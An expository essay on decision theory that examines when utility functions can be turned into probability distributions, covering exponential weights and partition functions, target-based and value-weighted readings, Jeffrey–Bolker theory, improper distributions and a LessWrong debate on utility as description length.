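# When utilities cannot be normalized into probability distributions

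## Utilities, probabilities and infinite sums

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It uses utilities, which measure how good the possible outcomes are, and probabilities, which measure how likely they are. There are several ways to turn utilities into probabilities. One gives each outcome a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so better outcomes are more probable. Each method works only if some total over the outcomes is finite. The total is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes, but it can be infinite when there are infinitely many or when utilities rise without limit, and then the method yields no probabilities. Infinite totals also cause an older problem in decision theory, which is that some gambles have no average utility.

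### How preferences fix a utility function

The outcome space is the set of all outcomes the decision-maker distinguishes. A gamble is a probability distribution over those outcomes. Economists often call it a "lottery", and philosophers a "prospect".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who ranks holidays in three cities, with Amsterdam last, Bangkok second and Cardiff first. This ranking doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

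The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4, three quarters of the way up, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying the utilities by any positive number and adding any constant gives an equally valid scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally valid for temperature. Bangkok's number is four times Amsterdam's only on the second scale, so that ratio is meaningless, but the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is meaningfully three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff because this holds on both scales.

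The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each utility weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a gamble offers a 20% chance of Amsterdam, a 30% chance of Bangkok and a 50% chance of Cardiff. Its expected utility on the first scale is 0.725, slightly worse than Bangkok for certain at 0.75. On the second scale the figures are 3.9 and 4, so Bangkok is still better. A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can reverse this preference. If Bangkok's utility on the first scale falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the order stays the same, but the gamble's expected utility is 0.68, which is now higher than Bangkok's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* makes the same point with two utility functions that rank a walker's three outcomes identically but lead to opposite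 choices about carrying an umbrella.

Why rank gambles by an average in the first place? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944, in the form of four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: the decision-maker can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
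- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

For a finite set of outcomes, preferences meet these conditions exactly when the expected values of some utility function rank the gambles in order of preference. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4. The proof generalizes the holiday example by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of getting the best outcome that makes a gamble between best and worst exactly as good as that outcome. Each utility on this scale is therefore a probability, but the utilities of different outcomes need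 not sum to one.

The construction needs a best and a worst outcome, which a finite set always has and an infinite set may lack. Extending the averaging rule to gambles with infinitely many outcomes is also a further assumption. In the dissertation *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) separates "Simple Expected Utility Theory", which covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, from the full theory, which also covers those with infinitely many. Goodsell uses the simple theory nearly throughout and stays neutral on the full one.

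### Normalizing

A probability distribution over a list of outcomes assigns each outcome a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. Normalizing turns other non-negative weights into a distribution by dividing each one by their total. For example, weights of 2, 3 and 5 total 10, so they become probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This works only if the total is positive and finite.

An infinite list of weights can have a finite total. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so normalizing them gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. But weights can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite total, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. The third and fourth together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last.

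Dividing utilities by their sum can give different probability distributions for the same preferences. In the holiday example, utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 become probabilities of 0, 3/7 and 4/7, while utilities of 1, 4 and 5, which represent the same preferences, become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. A sound method for turning utilities into probabilities therefore has to deal with the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

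"Normalize" can also mean rescaling a utility function so that it runs from 0 to 1, as it does in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), a paper on combining the preferences of several people. This also fails when utility is unbounded. For infinite sets of alternatives, the paper imposes its axioms only where each person has a best and a worst alternative. Rescaling can work where dividing by the total fails. For example, utilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on all lie between 0 and 1, but their sum is infinite.

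### No fair draw from the integers

The simplest case in which normalizing fails doesn't involve utility. No probability distribution can give every positive integer the same probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but they would sum to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were the same positive number. Even if each integer had a probability of one-millionth, the total for the first 1,000,001 integers would exceed 1.

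An infinite set can have a uniform distribution. The uniform distribution on the points between 0 and 1, for example, gives every single point probability zero and the interval from 0 to 1/2 probability one half. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, trace the difference between this case and the integers to countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of a sequence of non-overlapping sets add up to the probability of their union. The integers can be listed in a sequence, so if each has probability zero, the rule implies that the whole set has probability zero. The rule doesn't imply this for an interval, because its points cannot be listed in a sequence.

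Keeping the draw fair requires changing the definition of probability. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed to require additivity only for finitely many sets at a time. Each integer can then have probability zero while the whole set of integers has probability one. However, "uniform" no longer specifies a single distribution. *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2019) shows this with a draw from 0, 1, 2 and so on. If probability is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to n, the probability of drawing an even number approaches one half as n grows. If it is instead spread evenly over the even numbers up to 2n² and the odd numbers up to 2n + 1, the sets still grow to include every number, but the probability of drawing an even number approaches one. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) proposes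 a different way to keep the draw fair, which is to allow infinitesimal probabilities that are positive but smaller than any positive real number.

De Finetti kept the total of one and gave up countable additivity. Doing the reverse gives an improper distribution, a set of non-negative weights with an infinite total, used as if it were a probability distribution. The uniform improper distribution on the integers gives every integer the same positive weight, which can be any constant because only the ratios matter. Bayesian statisticians routinely start from improper distributions, as Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié describe in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (2026). They do so because multiplying the weights by the likelihood of the data can give a finite total, and therefore a proper distribution.

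An improper distribution is a poor guide to choice without data to turn it into a proper one. Under uniform weights on the positive integers, 3 and 7 are equally likely, and each has a probability of one tenth given that the number is among the first ten. But if every integer comes with a prize of utility 1, the weighted sum is infinite, even though the average should be 1.

### Sums with infinitely many terms

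When a gamble has infinitely many outcomes, its expected utility is an infinite sum. The sum's value, if it has one, is the number the running total approaches as one adds more terms.

An infinite sum converges absolutely if it still has a finite total when every minus sign is changed to a plus. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … equals 2/3, and changing the minus signs to plus signs gives 2. Reordering the terms of an absolutely convergent sum does not change its total.

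The value of other convergent sums depends on the order of their terms. The running total of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches about 0.693. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, so that the sum begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8, the total approaches half that, about 0.347, even though every term still appears exactly once. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann proved that any sum of this kind can be rearranged to approach any real number.

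The remaining sums diverge. The total of 1 + 1 + 1 + … passes every limit. (A sum can also diverge without growing, as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does by swinging between 1 and 0 for ever.)

The outcomes of a gamble come in no particular order, so its expected utility should not depend on the order in which the terms are added. Expected utility in the strict sense therefore requires absolute convergence, which means that the sum p₁|u₁| + p₂|u₂| + …, using the absolute value of each utility, must be finite. Mathematicians then call the utility function integrable under that distribution. The arbitrary choice of zero and unit for utility does not affect whether the sum is finite. Since the probabilities sum to one, moving the zero point by some amount raises the sum by at most that amount, and changing the unit multiplies the sum by a constant.

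Utilities without an upper limit can still be integrable. Suppose a gamble pays utility 1 with probability 1/2, utility 2 with probability 1/4, utility 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. There is no largest prize, but the expected utility is exactly 2 because the probabilities fall much faster than the prizes grow. In the St. Petersburg gamble, the prizes are instead 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time the probability halves, so every term of the sum is 1 and the sum diverges. Whether expected utility is finite therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the utility function.

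Normalizing is simpler in one respect because it adds weights that are never negative, so terms can't cancel and their order doesn't affect the total. The total is always either finite or infinite.

### Three things called "infinite utility"

The phrase "infinite utility" can refer to a single outcome that is infinitely good. The usual example is eternal life with God in Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of this reward, however small, makes it worth betting on God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) points out that such an outcome violates Continuity. On the holiday scale, a gamble between heaven and Amsterdam is better than Cardiff for certain if the chance of heaven is positive, and worse if the chance is zero. No such gamble is exactly as good as Cardiff, so no real number can serve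 as heaven's utility.

"Infinite utility" can also refer to utilities that are all finite but have no upper limit. If Amsterdam again has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, a one-in-a-million chance of some outcome, with Amsterdam otherwise, is better than Cardiff for certain when that outcome's utility is more than a million. If utility is unbounded above, such an outcome exists, and so does a better one that would make a one-in-a-billion chance worth taking. Goodsell puts the difference between the two senses in the order of the quantifiers. With unbounded utility, every chance has some outcome good enough to make it worth taking, whereas with infinite utility in the first sense, a single outcome is good enough for every chance.

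Finally, there may be infinitely many outcomes with bounded utilities, say between 0 and 1. Given any proper distribution over these outcomes, the expected utility exists and also lies between 0 and 1. But exponentiating the utilities and normalizing them does not produce a distribution. The exponential of a number between 0 and 1 is at least 1, so the sum of infinitely many such weights (the partition function) is infinite, and normalizing fails just as it does for a uniform distribution over the integers.

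The divergent totals at issue here arise mainly from finite utilities with no upper limit and from outcome spaces with infinitely many members. An unbounded utility function requires infinitely many outcomes, since a finite set would include a best one, but utilities over infinitely many outcomes can still be bounded. Infinitely good outcomes have a separate literature, much of it about Pascal's Wager. The question here is when one can turn a utility function into a probability distribution, and what follows when one cannot.

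## Four ways to read a utility function as a probability distribution

There are at least four ways to turn a utility function into a probability distribution. One weights outcomes exponentially by their utility. Another treats an outcome's utility as its chance of meeting an uncertain target. A third multiplies the probability someone already assigns to each outcome by that outcome's utility. The fourth, based on the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, mixes probability with probability times utility to get new probabilities that fit the same preferences. All four work on the holiday example, in which Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. With infinitely many outcomes or unbounded utility, they fail in different cases.

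### Exponential weights

The exponential reading gives each outcome x the probability

P(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = exp(αu(x₁)) + exp(αu(x₂)) + …

The inverse temperature α can be any positive number. The partition function Z is the sum of the weights over all outcomes. Both names come from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a particle has a certain energy, with low energy corresponding to high utility.

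For the three cities, a convenient choice is α = 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, because exp(αu) then equals 2^(4u). The weights are 1 for Amsterdam, 8 for Bangkok and 16 for Cardiff. They total 25, so the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64.

This reading works even though the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Changing the unit has the same effect as changing α. On the scale where the cities have utilities of 1, 4 and 5, setting α to ln 2 gives weights of 2, 16 and 32 and the same probabilities as before. One set of preferences therefore corresponds to a family of distributions, one for each α. A small α makes the distribution nearly uniform, and a large one puts almost all the probability on the best outcome. Nothing about the preferences is lost, since differences in log probability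 are proportional to differences in utility.

This reading works only if Z is finite. Toussaint (2024), in *Probabilities, Energy, Boltzmann, and Partition Function*, stresses that Z is a global property. An outcome's weight depends only on that outcome, but its probability also depends on all the others. If a fourth city had utility 5/4, its weight would be 32 and Cardiff's probability would fall from 0.64 to 0.28, though Cardiff would still be twice as probable as Bangkok.

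### Expected utility as code length

Information theory offers an interpretation of these probabilities. An efficient code uses short strings for common symbols and long strings for rare ones, as Morse code does with one dot for "e" and four signs for "q". The best code for a distribution P spends −log₂ P(x) bits on outcome x. With the probabilities above, that is 0.64 bits for Cardiff, 1.64 for Bangkok and 4.64 for Amsterdam. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over long messages.) Putting the exponential formula into this expression gives

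−log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − (α/ln 2)u(x)

which in the example is 4.64 − 4u(x). The first term is the same for every outcome, and the second falls as utility rises. Now take the holiday gamble, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three cities and an expected utility of 0.725. Its expected code length is 4.64 − 2.9 = 1.74 bits. Bangkok for certain needs 1.64 bits. The better option has the shorter expected code, and this holds in general, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected code length under a code designed for P. The translation also runs the other way, since any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability defines a utility function, log P(x). If Z is infinite, every outcome needs infinitely many bits, though the differences between outcomes can stay finite.

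The expected code length has two parts. Writing g(x) for the probabilities in the gamble,

−Σ g(x) log₂ P(x) = −Σ g(x) log₂ g(x) + Σ g(x) log₂ [g(x)/P(x)]

The first term on the right is the gamble's entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode its outcome with a code designed for the gamble itself. The second is the KL divergence of the gamble from P, the average number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for P instead. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the gamble above, the entropy is 1.49 bits and the divergence is 0.26. For Bangkok with certainty, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 1.64.

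Someone can maximize expected utility without trying to make the world resemble P. The gamble is much closer to P than a guaranteed trip to Bangkok is, but Bangkok is the better option because it has no entropy. Someone free to choose any distribution would choose a guaranteed trip to Cardiff, with an expected code length of 0.64 bits, over P, with 1.12 bits.

The conclusion does hold when every option has the same entropy. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, describes a paraglider who can attempt either of two mountains. The paraglider has a 0.6 chance of reaching a 1 km summit on one and a 0.4 chance of reaching a 1.5 km summit on the other, and failure on either leads to a chasm at height zero. The two options have equal entropy and equal expected height. An agent that minimizes KL divergence from its preferred distribution is indifferent between them, as is one that maximizes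 expected height. A risk-averse climber prefers the lower summit, so P would have to be derived from her utilities instead of the heights to match her choices.

Options with different entropies can be redescribed so that their entropies match. Suppose one option settles the outcome by flipping a coin and another by rolling a die. We can treat both throws as always happening, with the choice determining only which one settles the outcome. A full record of the throws then has the same entropy under either option. If the code treats all twelve combinations of throws as equally likely, recording them adds the same log₂ 12 bits to every option, and KL divergence alone ranks the options. So the slogan about making the world resemble a model can always be made true, but sometimes only by modeling a larger outcome space than the one the preferences were about.

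### Why the exponential?

Other increasing functions would also give better outcomes higher probabilities. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, derived the exponential from three axioms. They start with a system whose behaviour is random and suppose that the events it tends to bring about are the ones it finds desirable. The axioms are:

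- The utility of an event is a real number.
- Utilities add. The utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of coffee plus the utility of a croissant given coffee, minus a constant that reflects the arbitrary zero.
- More probable events have higher utility.

The proof also assumes that utility is a function f of probability. If we set the constant to zero for simplicity, the probability of two events together is the product pq and their utility is a sum, so f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Then f(1/4) is twice f(1/2), f(1/8) is three times f(1/2), and so on. Powers of any other probability can be bounded between powers of 1/2 as tightly as one likes, and because f is increasing, these bounds determine f for that probability too. Only a multiple of the logarithm fits, and inverting it gives exponential weights. (The multiple that Ortega and Braun call α is a temperature, the reciprocal of α here.)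 They assume finite probability spaces throughout, so the proof doesn't cover infinite totals.

Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) restates the axioms in terms of gains in utility, which removes the constant. Toussaint argues even more briefly, from the opposite direction, that a function that turns sums of energies into products of probabilities must be exponential.

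The weak point is the assumption that utility depends on probability, which also gives "utility" an unusual meaning. In the example, the event "Bangkok or Cardiff" has probability 0.96, more than either city alone, so on these axioms its utility is higher than Cardiff's. In ordinary expected utility theory, a gamble between the two cities is worse than getting Cardiff for certain. The axioms describe a system's tendencies and give someone with ordinary preferences over gambles no reason to exponentiate her utilities.

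In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) derive the logarithm from search effort. If each random draw hits a target with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/p. Drawing from P, it would take 25 draws on average to find Amsterdam and about 1.6 to find Cardiff. They require search effort to add up over successive stages of narrowing down, which makes it proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. The parameter α then sets the conversion rate between bits of search and units of utility.

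A more general version of the formula multiplies each exponential weight by a reference distribution q, which can represent what would happen by default:

P(x) = q(x)exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z is now the sum of q(x)exp(αu(x))

Let q be the gamble's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with α as before. The weights are 0.2, 2.4 and 8, which total 10.6, so the new probabilities are about 0.02, 0.23 and 0.75. As α falls towards zero, P approaches q instead of the uniform distribution. P also gives the best trade-off between high expected utility and a small KL divergence from q. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) states the condition for this result, which is again that Z is finite. Z is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes or when utility is bounded above.

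### The chance of meeting a target

The cumulative reading turns utilities into probabilities without exponentials. It rescales the utility function to run from 0 to 1:

F(x) = (u(x) − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

F(x) is then the probability that x is at least as good as a random target. The three cities already have utilities between 0 and 1, so F equals u. Bangkok meets the target with probability 3/4 and Cardiff always does, so the target must be Bangkok with probability 3/4 and Cardiff with probability 1/4. These probabilities are the increases in utility from each city to the next.

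Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that the expected utility of a gamble is the probability that it does at least as well as the target, if the two are independent. For the gamble above, this probability is 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.725, the same as its expected utility. A risk-averse person is then someone whose target is probably low, so they gain a lot by avoiding bad outcomes and little by moving from good to excellent ones.

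Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target might be the result of staying out of the decision altogether, a threshold for ruin that the person doesn't know exactly, or what someone in her position can fairly expect. They admit that none of these suggestions fully convinces them.

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended the result to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the probability density of a monetary target is the marginal utility of money, so an analyst could ask a client to sketch how likely various targets are and recover a utility function from the sketch. Abbas, in *An Information Theory For Preferences*, calls the derivative of a utility function a "utility density". If one knows only the order of some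 outcomes, Abbas recommends equal steps in utility, just as one might give equal probabilities to outcomes one knows nothing about. Five ranked outcomes would then have utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The cumulative reading keeps everything about the preferences and has no free parameter like α, but it needs utility to be bounded both above and below. Logarithmic utility of money, for example, is unbounded. Its density, 1/x, has an area of about 2.3 between 1 and 10, the same between 10 and 100, and so on without end, so the target has an improper distribution. Castagnoli and Li Calzi respond that any realistic set of prizes has limits, and they rescale utility within those limits. This preserves the ranking of gambles within the range, but the probabilities depend on where the range ends. If prizes run from 1 to 100, a prize of 10 meets the target with probability 1/2. If they run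 from 1 to 10,000, the probability is 1/4, and it falls towards zero as the upper limit rises.

Having infinitely many outcomes doesn't by itself prevent normalization. For example, utilities of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on give a target with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from the second outcome onwards, and these total 1. Exponential weights without a reference distribution have an infinite total for the same utilities.

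*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that when outcomes have several attributes that must each meet a separate target, the utility function cannot always be written as a joint cumulative distribution. Suppose a house has utility 0 if its price and location are both bad, 0.8 if exactly one is good, and 1 if both are. For this to be a joint cumulative distribution, the probability that the targets require both a good price and a good location would have to be 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.6.

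### Weighting probabilities by value

The value-weighted reading starts with a distribution p and a utility function that is never negative, and gives each outcome the probability

q(x) = p(x)u(x) / E[u]

where E[u] is the expected utility under p. Statisticians know this operation as size-biased sampling. If a school has one class of 10 pupils and one of 30, a randomly chosen class is equally likely to be either, but a randomly chosen pupil is three times as likely to be in the larger one.

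For the holiday gamble, p(x)u(x) is 0 for Amsterdam, 0.225 for Bangkok and 0.5 for Cardiff. Dividing these by their sum, 0.725, gives 0, 0.31 and 0.69, which are the cities' shares of the gamble's expected utility.

Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect the probabilities, but moving the zero does. On the scale of 1, 4 and 5, they become 0.05, 0.31 and 0.64, so Amsterdam no longer has probability zero. The reading therefore makes sense only where something outside the preferences fixes the zero. Expected utility must also be positive and finite, though utility itself can be unbounded. For the gamble in which outcome n has probability 1/2ⁿ and utility n, the new probabilities are 1/4, 1/4, 3/16, 1/8 and so on. In the St. Petersburg gamble, every outcome contributes the same amount to an infinite total, so the contributions cannot be normalized into probabilities.

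### Mixing probability and value

Jeffrey's theory drops the distinction between outcomes and gambles. Preferences apply to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", an example from Savage that Broome uses in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990). The swim might end in cramp, so its utility is the average of the utilities of swimming with and without cramp, weighted by the probability of each given a swim. Bolker's axioms require that every proposition can be divided further in this way. The cities therefore count here as broad propositions that never divide into final outcomes.

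Let V(A) be the probability of a proposition A multiplied by the utility of A. The averaging rule implies that V, like probability, is additive, so V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B) when A and B cannot both be true. "Bangkok or Cardiff" has probability 0.8 and V = 0.225 + 0.5 = 0.725, so its utility is 0.725/0.8, or about 0.91. This lies between the utilities of the two cities, unlike the utility that Ortega and Braun's axioms would give it.

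Since utility is the ratio of two additive quantities, V and P, one can replace both with mixtures of the two:

P′ = dP + cV and V′ = bP + aV

The new utility is U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d), which Broome calls a fractional linear transform of the old one. It ranks all propositions as before if ad > bc and P′ is still a probability distribution with a positive value for every proposition. *probability is real and value is complex* treats the pair P and V as a two-dimensional vector that one can rotate. In a related theory, Samet and Schmeidler characterize all pairs of probability and utility that represent the same preferences.

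The calculation is easiest when the zero of utility is the expected utility of the whole situation. Subtracting 0.725 gives the cities utilities of −0.725, 0.025 and 0.275. If we keep V and replace P with P′ = P + V, Amsterdam's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.055, while Bangkok's becomes about 0.31 and Cardiff's about 0.64. The new utilities are about −2.64, 0.02 and 0.22. Someone with the original probabilities and utilities thinks Amsterdam fairly likely and somewhat bad, and someone with the new ones thinks it unlikely and terrible, but they have the same preferences among propositions. Their preferences among von Neumann–Morgenstern gambles would differ, because those gambles attach stated probabilities to outcomes, whereas in Jeffrey's theory propositions have the probabilities that the person gives them.

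Probabilities must stay positive, which limits how much of V can be mixed into P. If P′ = P + cV, the new probability of a proposition is its old probability times 1 + cU, so 1 + cU must be positive for every proposition. In the example, c can lie anywhere between about −3.64 and 1.38. If utility has no upper limit, every negative c gives some very good proposition a negative probability, and if utility has no lower limit, every positive c does the same to some very bad proposition. When utility is unbounded in both directions, c must therefore be zero, so the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and only the zero and unit of utility remain arbitrary.

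Utility can be unbounded in this theory, but it must still be integrable. Broome's version includes the disjunction of any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, and every proposition in the ranking has a finite utility. The theory therefore allows utility to grow without bound across an infinite series of possibilities only if their probabilities shrink fast enough to keep the probability-weighted average utility finite.

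The value-weighted reading is a special case of this mixing, in which P′ is V divided by its total. It preserves the preferences if every utility is positive, and the matching utility function is −1/u. For example, if outcome n has probability 1/2ⁿ and utility n, then value-weighting the probabilities and changing the utilities to −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on leaves the ranking of every set of outcomes unchanged. The old utilities have no upper limit, but the new ones all lie between −1 and 0. So in Jeffrey's theory, preferences alone sometimes don't determine whether utility is bounded.

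### Do the readings explain anything?

One could object that these readings only rewrite the utility function. Bordley and LiCalzi say that no one can tell from choices that obey Savage's axioms whether a person is maximizing expected utility or her chance of meeting a target, and they treat the choice of language as a matter of convenience. The objection seems stronger for the exponential reading, because α is arbitrary. Cardiff has probability 0.64 in the example above but would have 0.47 if α were 1, and the preferences give no reason to choose either number.

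Ortega and colleagues argue that describing an agent by an objective explains more than listing its actions, because the objective includes a preference ordering that justifies them. But they concede in a footnote that one can construct an objective to fit any behaviour. Their argument is a reason for using utility functions, but not for thinking that the exponential of a utility function reveals anything further.

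The objection seems right about the bare equivalences, but it no longer holds once something other than preferences over gambles constrains the probabilities. Suppose P(x) is how often a person picks each city, as Ortega and Braun intend. If she picks Cardiff twice as often as Bangkok, α must be 4 ln 2, and the formula then predicts that she picks Bangkok eight times as often as Amsterdam, which could easily be false. Targets also gain content when they depend on the gamble. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who needs a higher return when inflation is high. The same return may then meet the target when inflation is low and miss it when inflation is high, and no single utility function of returns captures this.

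### Bounded, integrable and finite Z

With infinitely many outcomes, the cumulative reading requires bounded utility, the value-weighted and Jeffrey–Bolker readings require integrable utility, and the exponential reading requires a finite Z. These conditions are not interchangeable in general. The table shows this for outcomes n = 1, 2, 3, …, where outcome n has probability 1/2ⁿ. The fourth column uses the same probabilities as the reference distribution.

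| Utility of outcome n | Bounded? | Integrable? | Finite Z with the reference distribution? | Finite Z without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/2ⁿ | Yes | Yes | For every α | Never |
| n | No | Yes | Only if α is below ln 2 | Never |
| n² | No | Yes | Never | Never |
| 2ⁿ | No | No | Never | Never |
| −2ⁿ | No | No | For every α | For every α |

Given a reference distribution, bounded utility is always integrable and always gives a finite Z, but the first row shows that boundedness isn't enough without one. Integrable utility can give an infinite Z. When the utility of outcome n is n², the expected utility is 6, but Z is infinite because exp(αn²) eventually outgrows 2ⁿ however small α is. Z can also be finite when utility isn't integrable. In the last row, the expected utility diverges to minus infinity, but Z is finite because the exponential reduces the weights of terrible outcomes almost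 to nothing.

In the second row, whether a distribution exists depends on α. Z is finite when α is 0.69 and infinite when α is 0.7, although with finitely many outcomes both values would represent the same preferences equally well.

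## Infinitely many outcomes with equal prior weight

The exponential reading gives outcome x the probability exp(αu(x))/Z. Without a reference distribution, outcomes differ only in utility, so they all have equal weight before we exponentiate. If the outcomes form an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, these equal weights are the uniform improper distribution, whose total is infinite. The exponentials must then shrink fast enough for their sum Z to be finite, which strongly limits the utility function.

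### What a finite Z requires

No single weight can exceed the total. If Z is finite, exp(αu(x)) is therefore at most Z for every outcome, which means that

u(x) ≤ (ln Z)/α

So utility is bounded above. For any level L, however low, every outcome with a utility of at least L adds at least exp(αL) to the total, so there are at most Z/exp(αL) such outcomes. With α = 1 and Z = 100, for example, at most 100 outcomes have utility 0 or more, and at most about 2.2 million have utility −10 or more. All but finitely many outcomes therefore lie below any given level, so utility must fall without limit along the list. There must also be a best outcome, because only finitely many outcomes are at least as good as x₁.

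It follows that Z is infinite for any utility function with a lower bound, whether or not it also has an upper bound. Constant utility is the simplest example, since normalizing it would require a uniform distribution over the integers, which cannot exist. Bounding utility on both sides, a common remedy for infinite expected utilities, therefore guarantees that normalization fails here.

Utility must also fall fast enough for Z to be finite. If u(n) = −c ln n, the weight of outcome n is n^(−αc), and Z is finite only if αc exceeds 1. For example, when αc is 2, the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to about 1.64, but when αc is 1, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum. A utility of −n falls much faster and gives a finite Z for every positive α, while −ln(ln n), starting from n = 3, falls so slowly that Z is infinite for every α.

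Whether Z is finite depends on how many outcomes there are at each level of utility. If the number of outcomes with a utility of at least −L grows like exp(hL), Z is finite when α is above h and infinite when α is below it. Whether Z is finite can therefore depend on how finely we divide the outcome space. Suppose outcome n has utility −n, and we then distinguish 3ⁿ equally good versions of it, such as the ways to paint each of n objects in one of three colours. The preferences are the same, but Z is now the sum of 3ⁿexp(−αn), which is finite only if α exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10.

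### Can the distribution stay improper?

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a 2021 LessWrong post, John Wentworth (johnswentworth) used the code-length reading to argue that every expected utility maximizer can be seen as trying to make the world look like a particular model. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that code lengths can't go below zero bits, so some state of the world would have to be best, but utility functions such as the number of paperclips or pleasure minus pain have no upper limit.

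The derivation above supports Kokotajlo, because a finite Z always implies a best outcome. Another commenter, Sonata Green, reached a similar conclusion without exponentials. Suppose someone wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible. Each extra cubbyhole must shorten the wall's code, and code lengths are whole numbers of symbols. If a blank wall has a code of 20 symbols, the code for one cubbyhole has at most 19, the code for two has at most 18, and the possible lengths run out after 20 cubbyholes.

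Rohin Shah replied to Kokotajlo that higher utility requires a bigger world, and a bigger world takes more bits to describe before it is optimized. If the world has room for 10 paperclips, the unoptimized state might take 100 bits to describe and the perfect state 1 bit. With room for 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips, the unoptimized state might take 10¹⁰¹ bits, but the perfect state would still take only 1. This works for any finite limit on paperclips, but without a limit there is no perfect state to which the 1-bit description could be assigned.

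Wentworth's own reply was to leave the distribution improper. Let X be the number of paperclips and let utility equal X, but at first allow only numbers below n. Then

Zₙ = 1 + exp(α) + … + exp(α(n − 1)) = (exp(αn) − 1)/(exp(α) − 1)

and the code length of X in bits is

log₂ Zₙ − (α/ln 2)X

The first term goes to infinity as n grows, but it is the same for every X, so Wentworth treats it as a common reference point and keeps only the second term. Every number of paperclips takes infinitely many bits, but some take more than others by a definite amount.

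For example, if α is ln 2, each extra paperclip doubles the weight. When n is 10, Z is 1,023, so specifying nine paperclips takes about 1 bit and specifying three takes about 7. When n is 100, they take about 91 and 97 bits. The difference stays at 6 bits however large n becomes. Wentworth compares this to how information theory handles continuous quantities. Specifying a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits, so one drops an infinite term that all values share.

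### What survives the limit

The limit is mathematically sound. In *Approximation of improper priors*, Bioche and Druilhet (2013) define convergence of a sequence of probability distributions to an improper one. For a list of outcomes, the sequence converges if we can multiply each distribution by some positive number so that the weight of every outcome converges. In the paperclip case, multiplying by Zₙ gives X the weight exp(αX) once n exceeds X. Bioche and Druilhet proved that such a limit is unique apart from a constant factor, so the differences in code length are well defined.

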